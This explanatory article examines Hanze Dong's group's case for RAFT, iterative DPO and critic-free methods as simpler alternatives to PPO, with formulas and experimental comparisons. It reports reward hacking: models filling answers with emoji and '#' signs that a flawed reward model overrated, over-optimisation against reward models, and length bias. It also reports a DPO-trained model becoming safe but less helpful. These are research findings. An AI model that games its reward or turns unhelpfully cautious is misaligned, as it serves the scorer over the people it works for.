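# Hanze Dong's case for simpler alternatives to PPO in aligning language models

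## What does PPO do, and what does Dong object to in it?

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. Language-model developers adopted it to train models on human preferences, and it was the default method for this after ChatGPT appeared. Hanze Dong, a machine-learning researcher, has argued since 2023 that simpler methods are good enough. Microsoft lists him as a senior researcher. His web page, which dates from an earlier job at Salesforce, lists a doctorate in mathematics under Tong Zhang at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and core roles in two open-source training packages, LMFlow and RLHFlow. The open-source work partly explains his argument, since much of his complaint about PPO concerns what a project with only a few graphics processors can run.

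Dong's case rests on four papers, all written with co-authors. He and Wei Xiong, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, are credited equally on *RAFT* (2023), which they wrote with colleagues. Xiong is first author and Dong second on *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), whose first three authors contributed equally. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), by Dong, Xiong and colleagues, lists its four core contributors in random order. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), by Xiong, Yao and colleagues, lists Dong last but notes that he and Xiong contributed equally. Tong Zhang is an author of all four. "Dong's case" is therefore shorthand for a group's view, which could equally be attributed to Xiong.

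### From human preferences to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to each possible response $a$ to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over responses a policy, written $\pi(a|x)$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts the policy towards responses that people rate higher. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* breaks the process into three steps: training a model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, then optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

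The preferences come in pairs, because people struggle to give a response a reliable absolute mark but can usually say which of two they like better. The Bradley-Terry model turns those choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a reward $r(x,a)$ and that the chance of a person preferring $a^1$ to $a^2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(a^1 \succ a^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a^1) - r(x,a^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

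If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it 95%. Training sets the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Since only gaps count, the scores have no natural zero, which creates extra work when someone runs PPO.

Chasing the highest score outright goes wrong, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. In an early version of the *RAFT* experiments the reward model happened to score emoji and the # sign too highly, and the language model was soon scattering both at random through its answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_0$, usually the policy's own starting point:

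$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,a)] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. The best policy $\pi^*(a|x)$ is proportional to $\pi_0(a|x)\exp(r(x,a)/\eta)$, which is the starting model with each response reweighted according to its reward. Nobody can compute this policy directly, because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response, so practical methods have to approximate it from samples.

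### From Reinforce to PPO

The most basic way of doing so is Reinforce. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it (with the KL penalty folded into the score), and an update moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ along an estimate of the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|x) \,\big]$$

The $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ term is the direction that makes the sampled response more probable, and the reward sets the size and sign of the step. On average the step points in the direction that increases expected reward, but individual estimates can be very noisy.

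Suppose two responses to a prompt earn rewards of 5 and 6. Plain Reinforce pushes up the probability of both, and favors the better one only because its push is slightly larger. Subtracting a baseline of 5.5 changes the pushes to −0.5 for the weaker response and +0.5 for the better one. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the subtraction reduces noise without adding bias.

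PPO learns its baseline with a second network, the critic, which takes the text so far, $s_t$, and predicts the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes it as "a second model the size of the policy". The advantage, $A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, is the reward the response received minus the critic's prediction, and it varies from token to token. If an answer ends with a reward of 1, and a decisive token raises the critic's prediction from 0.4 to 0.7, that token has an advantage of 0.6 and the next one has an advantage of 0.3. PPO usually also mixes the critic's later predictions into $G_t$, in a proportion controlled by a setting called $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, only the actual outcome counts. Lower values reduce the noise but add bias wherever the critic is wrong.

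Generating responses is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, commonly one to four according to Lambert. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. To correct for this, PPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$. A ratio far from 1 can produce a destructively large update, and clipping is there to prevent it. For each token PPO maximises

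$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The *RAFT* paper's own PPO runs use $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Suppose a token has an old probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +2, and one step raises its probability to 0.11. The ratio is 1.1, both terms equal 2.2, and the gradient keeps pushing the probability up. Another step takes it to 0.13. The unclipped term is then 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum, 2.4, doesn't change with $\theta$, so the gradient is zero and the token gets no further push from this batch. Clipping removes the gradient only when the probability has moved too far in the intended direction. If the advantage were −2 and the probability had still risen to 0.13, the minimum would be the unclipped −2.6, and the gradient would push the probability back down.

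### The complaints: memory, tuning and cost

Dong's most concrete objection to PPO is its memory use. In RLHF, PPO keeps the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic loaded at once. In 2023, Dong and colleagues had eight A40 GPUs with 48 gigabytes each, and ran out of memory when they tried PPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They used a 3-billion-parameter one instead, and even then trained the policy with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of the full weights. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, mostly at Cohere, raised the same objection in *Back to Basics* (2024), noting that PPO needs up to four models. *ReMax*, which proposes a Reinforce-style method with no critic, reports that the method saves about 46% of GPU memory compared with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model.

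In some settings, PPO no longer needs all four models. When the task is mathematics, an automatic check of the final answer can replace the reward model. Lambert observes that many projects training reasoning models also switch off the KL penalty, which removes the need for the reference model. That leaves only the policy and the critic, so for this kind of training the memory objection now applies only to the critic.

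The difficulty of tuning PPO is harder to measure. In December 2023 Xiong and colleagues called PPO unstable, inefficient and sensitive to both its hyper-parameters (settings chosen before training) and details of the code. They added that its success at OpenAI had not been widely reproduced. The 2024 paper by Dong and colleagues says that getting the best out of PPO takes an extensive search over settings, that each trial is an expensive training run when the model is large, and that open-source groups "usually cannot afford" the effort.

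The evidence for that sensitivity comes mostly from earlier work by others. The papers cite a 2019 study of machine translation by Choshen and colleagues and a 2020 study of deep policy gradients by Engstrom and colleagues, both older than ChatGPT. The group's own evidence is thinner. In the *RAFT* experiments, they subtracted a constant, 4.82, from every reward so that PPO started near zero, because the scores have no natural zero and recentring them typically steadies PPO. They tried three KL weights and two learning rates and otherwise kept most of a software library's defaults. That is a reasonable search for a small team, but it doesn't show how PPO behaves when used by people who have tuned it for years. The resources PPO requires make it unattractive to open projects and also make it likely that their PPO baselines are under-tuned.

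### Is text an easier problem than PPO was built for?

In the 2025 paper, Xiong and colleagues also argue that many of PPO's more sophisticated components "may be unnecessary" for text generation. PPO comes from work on games and simulated control, where the same action in the same situation can have different results. In text generation, the next state is simply the current text plus the chosen token, and they reason that these deterministic transitions bring "relatively lower variance". With less variance, the network PPO uses to reduce it would be less useful.

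They give the idea little more than a sentence, but Ahmadian and colleagues had already argued it more fully and tested it. Their main reason was that RLHF starts from a strong pre-trained model, which puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, so erratic updates are unlikely. When they trained a Llama model of 7 billion parameters using PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went down, so the model did worse the more its updates relied on the critic's predictions. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference.

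This is decent evidence for chat and summarisation, where those experiments took place, but it doesn't show that text generation is always a low-variance problem. *EVPO* (2026) attributes the remaining randomness to the model's own future tokens, and a long response has many of them. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) proved an upper limit on the variance of a plain Reinforce gradient that grows in proportion to the number of steps. This shows only that the noise could grow with length. Their training runs, more than 1,200 in all and 96 of them with language models, are consistent with such growth, because training without a critic needed larger batches to catch up with PPO on longer and more complex tasks. The argument from determinism is therefore weaker for long responses, which the field has been moving towards, than for short ones.

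Dong's group disagrees with Ahmadian's about clipping. When Xiong and colleagues added the probability ratio to one of their methods without the clip, it performed worse than with neither. They guess that clipping is rare but happens exactly when the ratio is furthest from 1. The group's later methods keep clipping, so the part of PPO that Dong's case questions is the critic.

### Three claims and three replacements

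Dong's papers claim that the alternatives to PPO produce equally good models, need fewer computing resources, and train more stably. These are separate claims, since a method could fit on a small machine and never crash but still produce a slightly worse model. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the budget of whoever is training the model.

The group proposed three replacements in turn. RAFT repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own best-ranked responses. Iterative DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and draws new pairs from the current model in each round. The third option keeps the policy gradient and drops the critic. GRPO, the best-known method of this type, uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as its baseline. The group's own variant, Reinforce-Rej, also discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong.

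Dong does not reject reinforcement learning, or even PPO, in making these objections. The framework in *RLHF Workflow* can use any algorithm that approximately solves the KL-penalised objective. Dong and colleagues chose DPO for its simplicity, but they say PPO would fit equally well and leave studying the reinforcement-learning route to later work. By 2025 the group was describing RAFT itself as "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for training language models after pre-training.

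## Can training only on the best-ranked answers match PPO?

RAFT, short for Reward rAnked FineTuning, was the group's first replacement for PPO. It builds on an older technique called best-of-K sampling, in which the model drafts K responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This works well, but generating each answer takes K times as much compute. RAFT moves the extra sampling to training, where the model learns to imitate its own highest-scoring responses.

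### How RAFT works

In each round, the current policy generates K responses to each prompt in a batch (2,048 prompts in the paper's language-model runs). The reward model scores them, and Dong and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. They then fine-tune the policy on those responses with the ordinary supervised loss, which raises the probability of each token in them. The fine-tuned policy generates responses to the next batch, and the rounds continue until the reward levels off.

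Suppose that 20% of a model's responses to some prompt are good, and that the reward model always scores a good response above a bad one. Four responses would all be bad with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so best-of-4 would produce a good response 59% of the time. If fine-tuning taught the model to imitate best-of-4 perfectly, a single response in the second round would be good 59% of the time. Four of those responses would all be bad only 3% of the time, so best-of-4 would produce a good one 97% of the time.

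Drawing 16 responses per prompt from the original model would also give 97%, because (0.8⁴)⁴ is 0.8¹⁶, but two rounds of four need only eight. The difference grows quickly with more rounds. Under the same assumption, five rounds of four would match best-of-1,024 with 20 responses per prompt.

Dong and colleagues make the case for iteration with a bound. If the rewards lie in a range of width $B$, then

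$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le K} r(x,a_i)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)\big] + \sqrt{\tfrac{B^2}{2}\log K}$$

The left side is the average reward of best-of-K, and the square root limits how far it can exceed the average reward of a single draft. Going from K = 8 to K = 32 quadruples the sampling but raises that limit by only 29%, whereas another round of training starts from a higher average. At a sampling temperature of 0.85 (temperature sets how random the drafts are), the paper's runs reached a final reward of 2.180 with K = 8, 2.251 with K = 16 and 2.329 with K = 32.

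In practice, imitation is much worse than the example assumes. At temperature 1.0, best-of-32 from the starting model had an average reward of 3.43, but the model that RAFT trained with K = 32 finished at 2.294. The two measurements used different sampling settings, so the size of the gap is approximate. Still, ten or more rounds of RAFT apparently raised the reward less than one round of perfect imitation would have.

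RAFT saves memory because its three steps never overlap. A developer can load the policy to write responses, swap it for the reward model to score them, and then load the policy again for fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues say they could therefore run RAFT with a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the machine where PPO had run out of memory with a 7-billion one. Developers can also inspect the intermediate dataset. When the filtered responses suddenly became less varied, Dong and colleagues found that the reward model was rewarding emoji, and they cleaned or deleted the affected samples before training.

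RAFT also doesn't need the recentring that steadies PPO, because adding ten to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change which response ranks highest. The reward's scale matters only when RAFT uses its optional KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward before ranking, because the scale then affects the balance between the two. The penalty also requires probabilities from the reference model, and the main RAFT runs leave it out.

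### The 2023 experiment

Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on the preferred replies, and started both methods from that fine-tuned model. They measured each model's average reward on 4,608 held-out prompts and its perplexity, which is lower when the model better predicts held-out preferred replies. A sharp rise in perplexity suggests that training for higher reward has damaged the model's fluency.

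| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.1 (main baseline) | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, K = 8, temperature 1.0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, K = 32, temperature 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

RAFT with K = 32 beat the main PPO baseline on both measures. GPT-4 and seven human experts also compared responses to 100 prompts. GPT-4 preferred RAFT on 65 and PPO on 32, and the humans preferred RAFT on 66 and PPO on 14, with ties on the rest.

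GPT-4 favoured RAFT over PPO with the weaker KL penalty by 69 to 28, but human judges favoured it by only 44 to 32, a margin that chance could easily produce on 100 prompts. RAFT's responses were also about a quarter longer than that PPO model's, and human judges often reward length. GPT-4 had instructions to disregard length but may still have favoured longer responses.

The rewards are also closer than they appear in the headline comparison. PPO with the weaker penalty reached 2.16, slightly above RAFT's 2.143 with K = 8 at the same sampling temperature. PPO had worse perplexity, so RAFT still balanced reward and perplexity better, but its clear lead in reward depended on drawing 32 responses per prompt.

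RAFT also trained faster, taking 5 hours with K = 8 and about 7 hours with K = 32, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours. That PPO run used a KL weight of 0.01, and its reward isn't in the paper's tables, so the speed and quality comparisons involve different PPO models.

A bigger problem is that Dong and colleagues trained all of the model's weights with RAFT, but used LoRA for PPO and searched only briefly over PPO's settings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm is better when memory is plentiful.

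Reward is also an awkward main metric, since both methods were trained to increase it. To check for this problem, Dong and colleagues trained against smaller, less accurate reward models and used the 3-billion-parameter one as a stand-in for true quality. With both RAFT and PPO, the larger model's score rose and then fell while the training reward kept rising or levelled off, so both methods still need to be stopped early. With the weakest reward model, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO, but its score then fell considerably.

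Dong and colleagues concede that RAFT may not outperform PPO when the goal is only a slight change to the model. RAFT's early rounds change the model a lot, and its advantage in perplexity appeared only after the reward passed about 1.85.

### RAFT's relatives and how they fare against PPO

The idea of training a model on its own best output predates RAFT. In 2017, Anthony and colleagues introduced expert iteration, which alternates between building an "expert" stronger than the current policy, for instance by search or selection, and training the policy to copy the expert. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024), which Dong co-wrote, describes RAFT as an example of this approach.

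STaR, from 2022, applied a similar loop to reasoning problems, keeping solutions that reached the right answer. ReST, from 2023, fine-tunes on high-reward responses much as RAFT does. Dong and colleagues describe RRHF, also from 2023, as independent, concurrent work. RRHF draws candidate responses from a range of sources, while RAFT mainly samples them from the current policy. RAFT was new mostly in proposing this loop as a general substitute for PPO.

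Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind later developed a more elaborate version in *BOND*. It uses a mixture of two KL divergences to move the policy's distribution towards the best-of-N distribution. They report that it improved Gemma models more than other RLHF algorithms did.

Independent comparisons with PPO give mixed results. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with PPO on school mathematics in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. For expert iteration, they drew 96 solutions per question, kept every distinct correct one, and retrained from the original model each round. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 48% of the test problems before either method, 53% after expert iteration, and 51% after PPO. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 48% with expert iteration and 46% with the best PPO variant.

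Both methods needed a similar order of magnitude of samples. Havrilla and colleagues attribute this to limited exploration, since neither method took the models far beyond solutions they could already produce. If that is right, a more sophisticated algorithm had few new solutions to learn from. But their PPO runs also used LoRA, so the comparison shares a weakness with Dong's.

For summarisation, Ahmadian and colleagues found that RAFT with K = 4 beat reference answers 73.2% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO. On HH-RLHF with a Llama model the gap was much wider, 63.3% against 32.0%, but the PPO model's answers averaged under 17 tokens and RAFT's about 62. A PPO model that answers requests for help so briefly has probably gone wrong in training, so the summarisation result is more believable.

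In the same experiments, RLOO did better than RAFT in every setting where both used the same number of samples. RLOO is a Reinforce variant that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. On reward, RLOO with two samples per prompt roughly matched or beat RAFT with four. RAFT discards every response but the highest-scoring one, so the model never learns directly from the bad ones.

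Ahmadian and colleagues also found that RAFT lost far more reward than RLOO when they added heavy noise to the scores. Dong and colleagues had found RAFT steadier than PPO under noise. These results are compatible, because the two tests compared RAFT with different methods and Dong's used milder noise. Noise can change which response to a prompt ranks highest only if it shifts the responses' scores by different amounts.

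The main evidence against RAFT's approach comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which also started from LLaMA-7B. Human judges preferred its PPO model's answers to those of OpenAI's Davinci003 55.1% of the time. Expert iteration scored 45.7%, hardly better than the 44.3% of the model both started from. Best-of-1,024 sampling scored 50.7%, so the reward model could pick out better answers, but fine-tuning on selected answers captured little of the benefit.

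However, Dubois and colleagues ran only one round of expert iteration in that comparison, and Dong's argument depends on repeating the process. They had put more work into PPO, starting the critic from the reward model, changing how the code normalised advantages, and tuning the KL weight. They also found that their judges preferred longer answers, which PPO produced. The result shows that carefully tuned PPO can clearly beat one round of expert iteration. None of these studies compares many rounds of RAFT with a fully trained and convincingly tuned PPO baseline, so they leave open whether RAFT can match PPO at its best.

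### Who took it up?

RAFT's clearest route into open-source practice is LMFlow, a fine-tuning toolkit that Dong helped build. *LMFlow* (Diao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents RAFT as the toolkit's method for reward optimisation. Dong's web page lists more than 8,000 GitHub stars for LMFlow and a best-demo award at NAACL 2024, a language-processing conference. It is unclear how many LMFlow users ran RAFT, since the toolkit also handles pretraining, instruction tuning and other tasks.

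Meta used essentially the same algorithm at a far larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) calls it "rejection sampling fine-tuning". Meta's team drew K responses per prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, fine-tuned on these best responses and repeated the process. They sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter chat model and trained the smaller models on its best responses. Dong and colleagues had tried this kind of distillation on a small scale. GPT-Neo-2.7B reached a reward of 0.739 when trained on LLaMA-7B's best responses, compared with 0.210 when trained on its own.

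Meta also ran into a problem that the RAFT paper doesn't report. The third version of the chat model, trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data.

Meta's Llama 2 team does not cite the RAFT paper. It cites Bai and colleagues (2022) for choosing the best of K outputs, Deng and colleagues (2019) for a similar re-ranking strategy, and Scialom and colleagues (2020) for fine-tuning on the ranked samples. All three papers predate RAFT, so the two teams probably arrived at the method independently from the same earlier work. Llama 2 is good evidence that the method works at scale, but it does little to show that Dong's paper persuaded anyone to use it.

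Llama 2 is even weaker evidence that rejection sampling can replace PPO. Meta used only rejection sampling through the fourth version of the chat model, and by the third version its own reward models already rated Llama 2 above ChatGPT for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But after the fourth version, Meta applied PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model.

Meta kept rejection sampling for Llama 3, again citing Bai and colleagues. The team typically drew 10 to 30 responses per prompt, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Developers of reasoning models sometimes reverse the order. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes them running reinforcement learning first, then filtering the resulting model's outputs and mixing them into a fine-tuning set of around 800,000 examples.

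## Does iterative DPO match PPO?

Dong's second replacement for PPO, iterative DPO, builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so unlike RAFT it also learns from the rejected ones.

### How DPO works

DPO starts from the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, $\pi^*(a|x) = \pi_0(a|x)\exp(r(x,a)/\eta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant. Solving for the reward gives

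$$r(x,a) = \eta \log \frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)} + \eta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels. Putting the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ turns the usual loss for a reward model into a loss for the policy itself. Let $h_\theta(x,a) = \eta\,[\log \pi_\theta(a|x) - \log \pi_0(a|x)]$, which is the reward that the policy implies for a response, leaving out the $Z(x)$ term. For a preferred response $a^w$ and a rejected response $a^l$, the loss is

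$$-\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,a^w) - h_\theta(x,a^l)\big)$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The gap between the two $h_\theta$ values is then 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a person prefers $a^w$. Reaching 73% would require the ratio of the two responses' probabilities to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Over 200 tokens, a change of about 5% per token is enough to produce that.

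Training this way needs only the policy and the reference model. It involves no critic and generates no text.

### Why collect new pairs?

Ordinary DPO uses pairs from a dataset collected before training, often using other models. The loss depends only on responses in that dataset, but the policy soon starts writing different ones. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 work, where responses became on average more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as probable as under the starting model. A dataset sampled from the starting model would almost never contain such responses.

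In their 2023 theory paper, Xiong and colleagues work out which new responses are worth comparing. One policy, the "main agent", is the best according to the comparisons collected so far. A second policy, the "enhancer", is chosen to produce responses whose reward relative to the main agent's is most uncertain, but it may differ from the main agent only as far as the expected information justifies. Each round of comparisons therefore reduces the uncertainty where it is large. They prove that if the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features, getting within $\epsilon$ of the best policy takes roughly $d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms, even if the initial dataset covers the possible responses poorly.

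Nobody can calculate this uncertainty exactly for a neural network, so practical versions rely on rules of thumb. The proof is a good argument for collecting new comparisons, but not for preferring DPO to PPO, because the framework can use either one and PPO already trains on its own current responses.

Xiong and colleagues tested the idea on a 3-billion-parameter model, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Ordinary DPO reached a reward of 2.15 with about 77,000 comparisons. Iterative DPO reached 2.67 with the same number of comparisons, 52,000 of them on new responses. Another variant achieved most of this gain, reaching 2.59, without further judgements from the 13-billion-parameter model. It fitted a separate reward model to the original comparisons and used that to label new responses. The paper compares these methods with each other and with RAFT, but not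 with PPO.

### The RLHF Workflow recipe

The 2024 recipe relies on that kind of substitute labelling because open projects can rarely afford fresh human judgements. Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on public preference datasets. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to follow instructions, then ran three rounds of DPO on it.

Each round used 20,000 prompts. The current policy wrote 8 or 16 responses to each (the paper gives both figures), half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became the preferred and rejected responses. Dong and colleagues then trained on the pairs for two epochs, keeping the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout. Pairing the best response with the worst is their practical substitute for the enhancer, since it makes the two responses as different as possible without moving far from the current policy.

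The reward model stays fixed, so further rounds can't correct its mistakes. Under the 2023 paper's definition, this would count as offline learning, because only methods that collect new human feedback during training are "online".

The results on chat benchmarks were strong. In AlpacaEval-2, a GPT-4 model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Preview, and the length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard also use a language model as the judge.

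| Model | AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| Meta's LLaMA-3-8B instruct model | 22.9 | 8.16 | 20.6 |
| Starling-7B-beta, trained with PPO | 25.8 | 8.12 | 23.0 |

However, Dong and colleagues did not train their own PPO model. Starling has a different base model, and Meta used rejection sampling, DPO and PPO together on its own data. The table therefore shows that the whole recipe was competitive with other groups' recipes in 2024, but it is weak evidence of how DPO compares with PPO when everything else is equal.

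The choice of reward model mattered at least as much as iteration. When Dong and colleagues replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, an older open model with a stronger preference for long answers, iterative DPO scored 20.7 on AlpacaEval-2, lower than ordinary DPO in the table.

Subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each character in a response also had a large effect. Average response length on Arena-Hard fell from 656 to 382, while the AlpacaEval-2 score rose from 31.3 to 38.1. The Arena-Hard score, which had no length control, fell from 29.1 to 22.1. Because the two scores moved about seven points in opposite directions, it is hard to treat either as a measure of general quality.

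Dong and colleagues warn about overfitting to benchmarks. They could reach 44.84 on AlpacaEval-2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but performance on academic tests then dropped significantly, so they chose which model to release by having people evaluate answers to randomly chosen prompts. On academic tests, iteration added little to ordinary DPO. Accuracy rose from 79.8% to 80.7% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 63.4% to 64.6% on HumanEval, a coding test, still below the starting model's 65.2%.

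### The case for PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), came out a month before *RLHF Workflow* and is the most direct challenge. They argue that DPO can produce policies that PPO never would, and give an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss is as low as possible whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimizes it. PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty for giving a response that the reference model never gives is infinite.

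This depends heavily on the third response having a reference probability of exactly zero. Language models normally give every possible response some probability, however small. If the third response has a reference probability of one in a million and $\eta$ is 0.1, a reward model that overrates it by about 1.3 points relative to the first makes the two equally likely under PPO's ideal policy. A slightly larger error makes the third response dominate. The dataset can't rule out such an error because it never includes the third response. When every response has positive reference probability, any policy with positive probabilities that fits DPO's data is also the ideal PPO policy for some reward model that fits the data equally well. The example therefore doesn't establish a strict difference between the methods for real language models.

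In practice, DPO may still favor responses missing from its training data. PPO has some protection because its reward model may score unseen responses sensibly and its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely. Iterative DPO also has some protection, because a bad response that the policy starts to favor is likely to appear in the next round's samples, where a good reward model can mark it as rejected.

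The experiments are harder to dismiss. Xu and colleagues compared PPO with an iterative version of DPO on dialogue, safety and competitive programming. The dialogue and safety results below are for Llama-2-7B, and the programming results are for Code Llama 34B.

| Method | Dialogue reward | Safe responses | Helpfulness | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
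| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO before tuning | 0.706 | – | – | 18.0% | – |
| PPO after tuning | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, a reward model that neither method trained against scored PPO higher, but human and GPT-4 judges favored it only slightly. Humans preferred PPO on 38 prompts and iterative DPO on 33, with 29 ties, and GPT-4 favored PPO 36 to 28. Either margin could easily be due to chance. The safety results are more worrying for iterative DPO, which made the model almost perfectly safe but less helpful than it was before that training.

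The gap is widest in programming. APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes their tests. Iterative DPO made the model worse on both, although the labels from the tests were nearly perfect.

Xu and colleagues did not use Dong's recipe for these experiments. On APPS they sampled five programs per problem, and when none was correct they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Many of the preferred programs were therefore ones the model would not have written, and iteration is supposed to remove that mismatch. On code, they also trained for one epoch with DPO and 16 with PPO, although they say they stopped DPO because performance was getting worse. In the safety experiments they replaced the reference model after every round. Xiong and colleagues had warned that this lets the policy drift until the reward dominates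 the objective, which may have contributed to the safe but unhelpful answers.

The PPO tuning results support both sides. With a batch size of 64, PPO lowered the introductory APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterative DPO's 34.2%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A small team that ran PPO without these changes would have concluded that DPO was better, which is what Dong's group had complained about. But all three changes were already known, and with them PPO clearly beat iterative DPO. On dialogue, which is closer to what Dong's group was training for, PPO scored higher than iterative DPO even before tuning.

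Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, reached a milder conclusion. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI with both methods on five preference datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It was 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. They ran DPO on fixed datasets, which is the method Dong was trying to improve on, and did not test iterative DPO. In their experiments, better preference data mattered more than the algorithm, raising scores for truthfulness and instruction following by up to 8 points over the starting model.

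### When do the two approaches diverge?

Later theory suggests why the results vary so much. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2026), Shi, Song and colleagues compare DPO with methods that, like PPO, train against a separate reward model. The two approaches reach the same result if data is unlimited and the models can represent both the true reward and the best policy. If the policy model can't represent the best policy but the reward model is accurate, the reward-based approach can do better, and collecting new pairs doesn't necessarily close the gap. This fits the programming results, where tests provide an almost perfect reward.

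DPO has the advantage in the opposite case, when the reward model is too limited and the policy model is not, because it learns directly from true preferences. But Dong's recipe gets its labels from a reward model, so it inherits that model's errors much as PPO does.

Shi and colleagues also prove that DPO can need far more data than learning a reward model. In a simplified task with two-token responses, where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, a reward model's error can shrink as $k\log d/n$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only as $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons for the same error. This is a stronger argument against ordinary DPO than against Dong's version, which also learns a reward model from the human comparisons and can then use it to label as many new pairs as needed. The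 experiments by Shi and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, so they test the theory at a very small scale.

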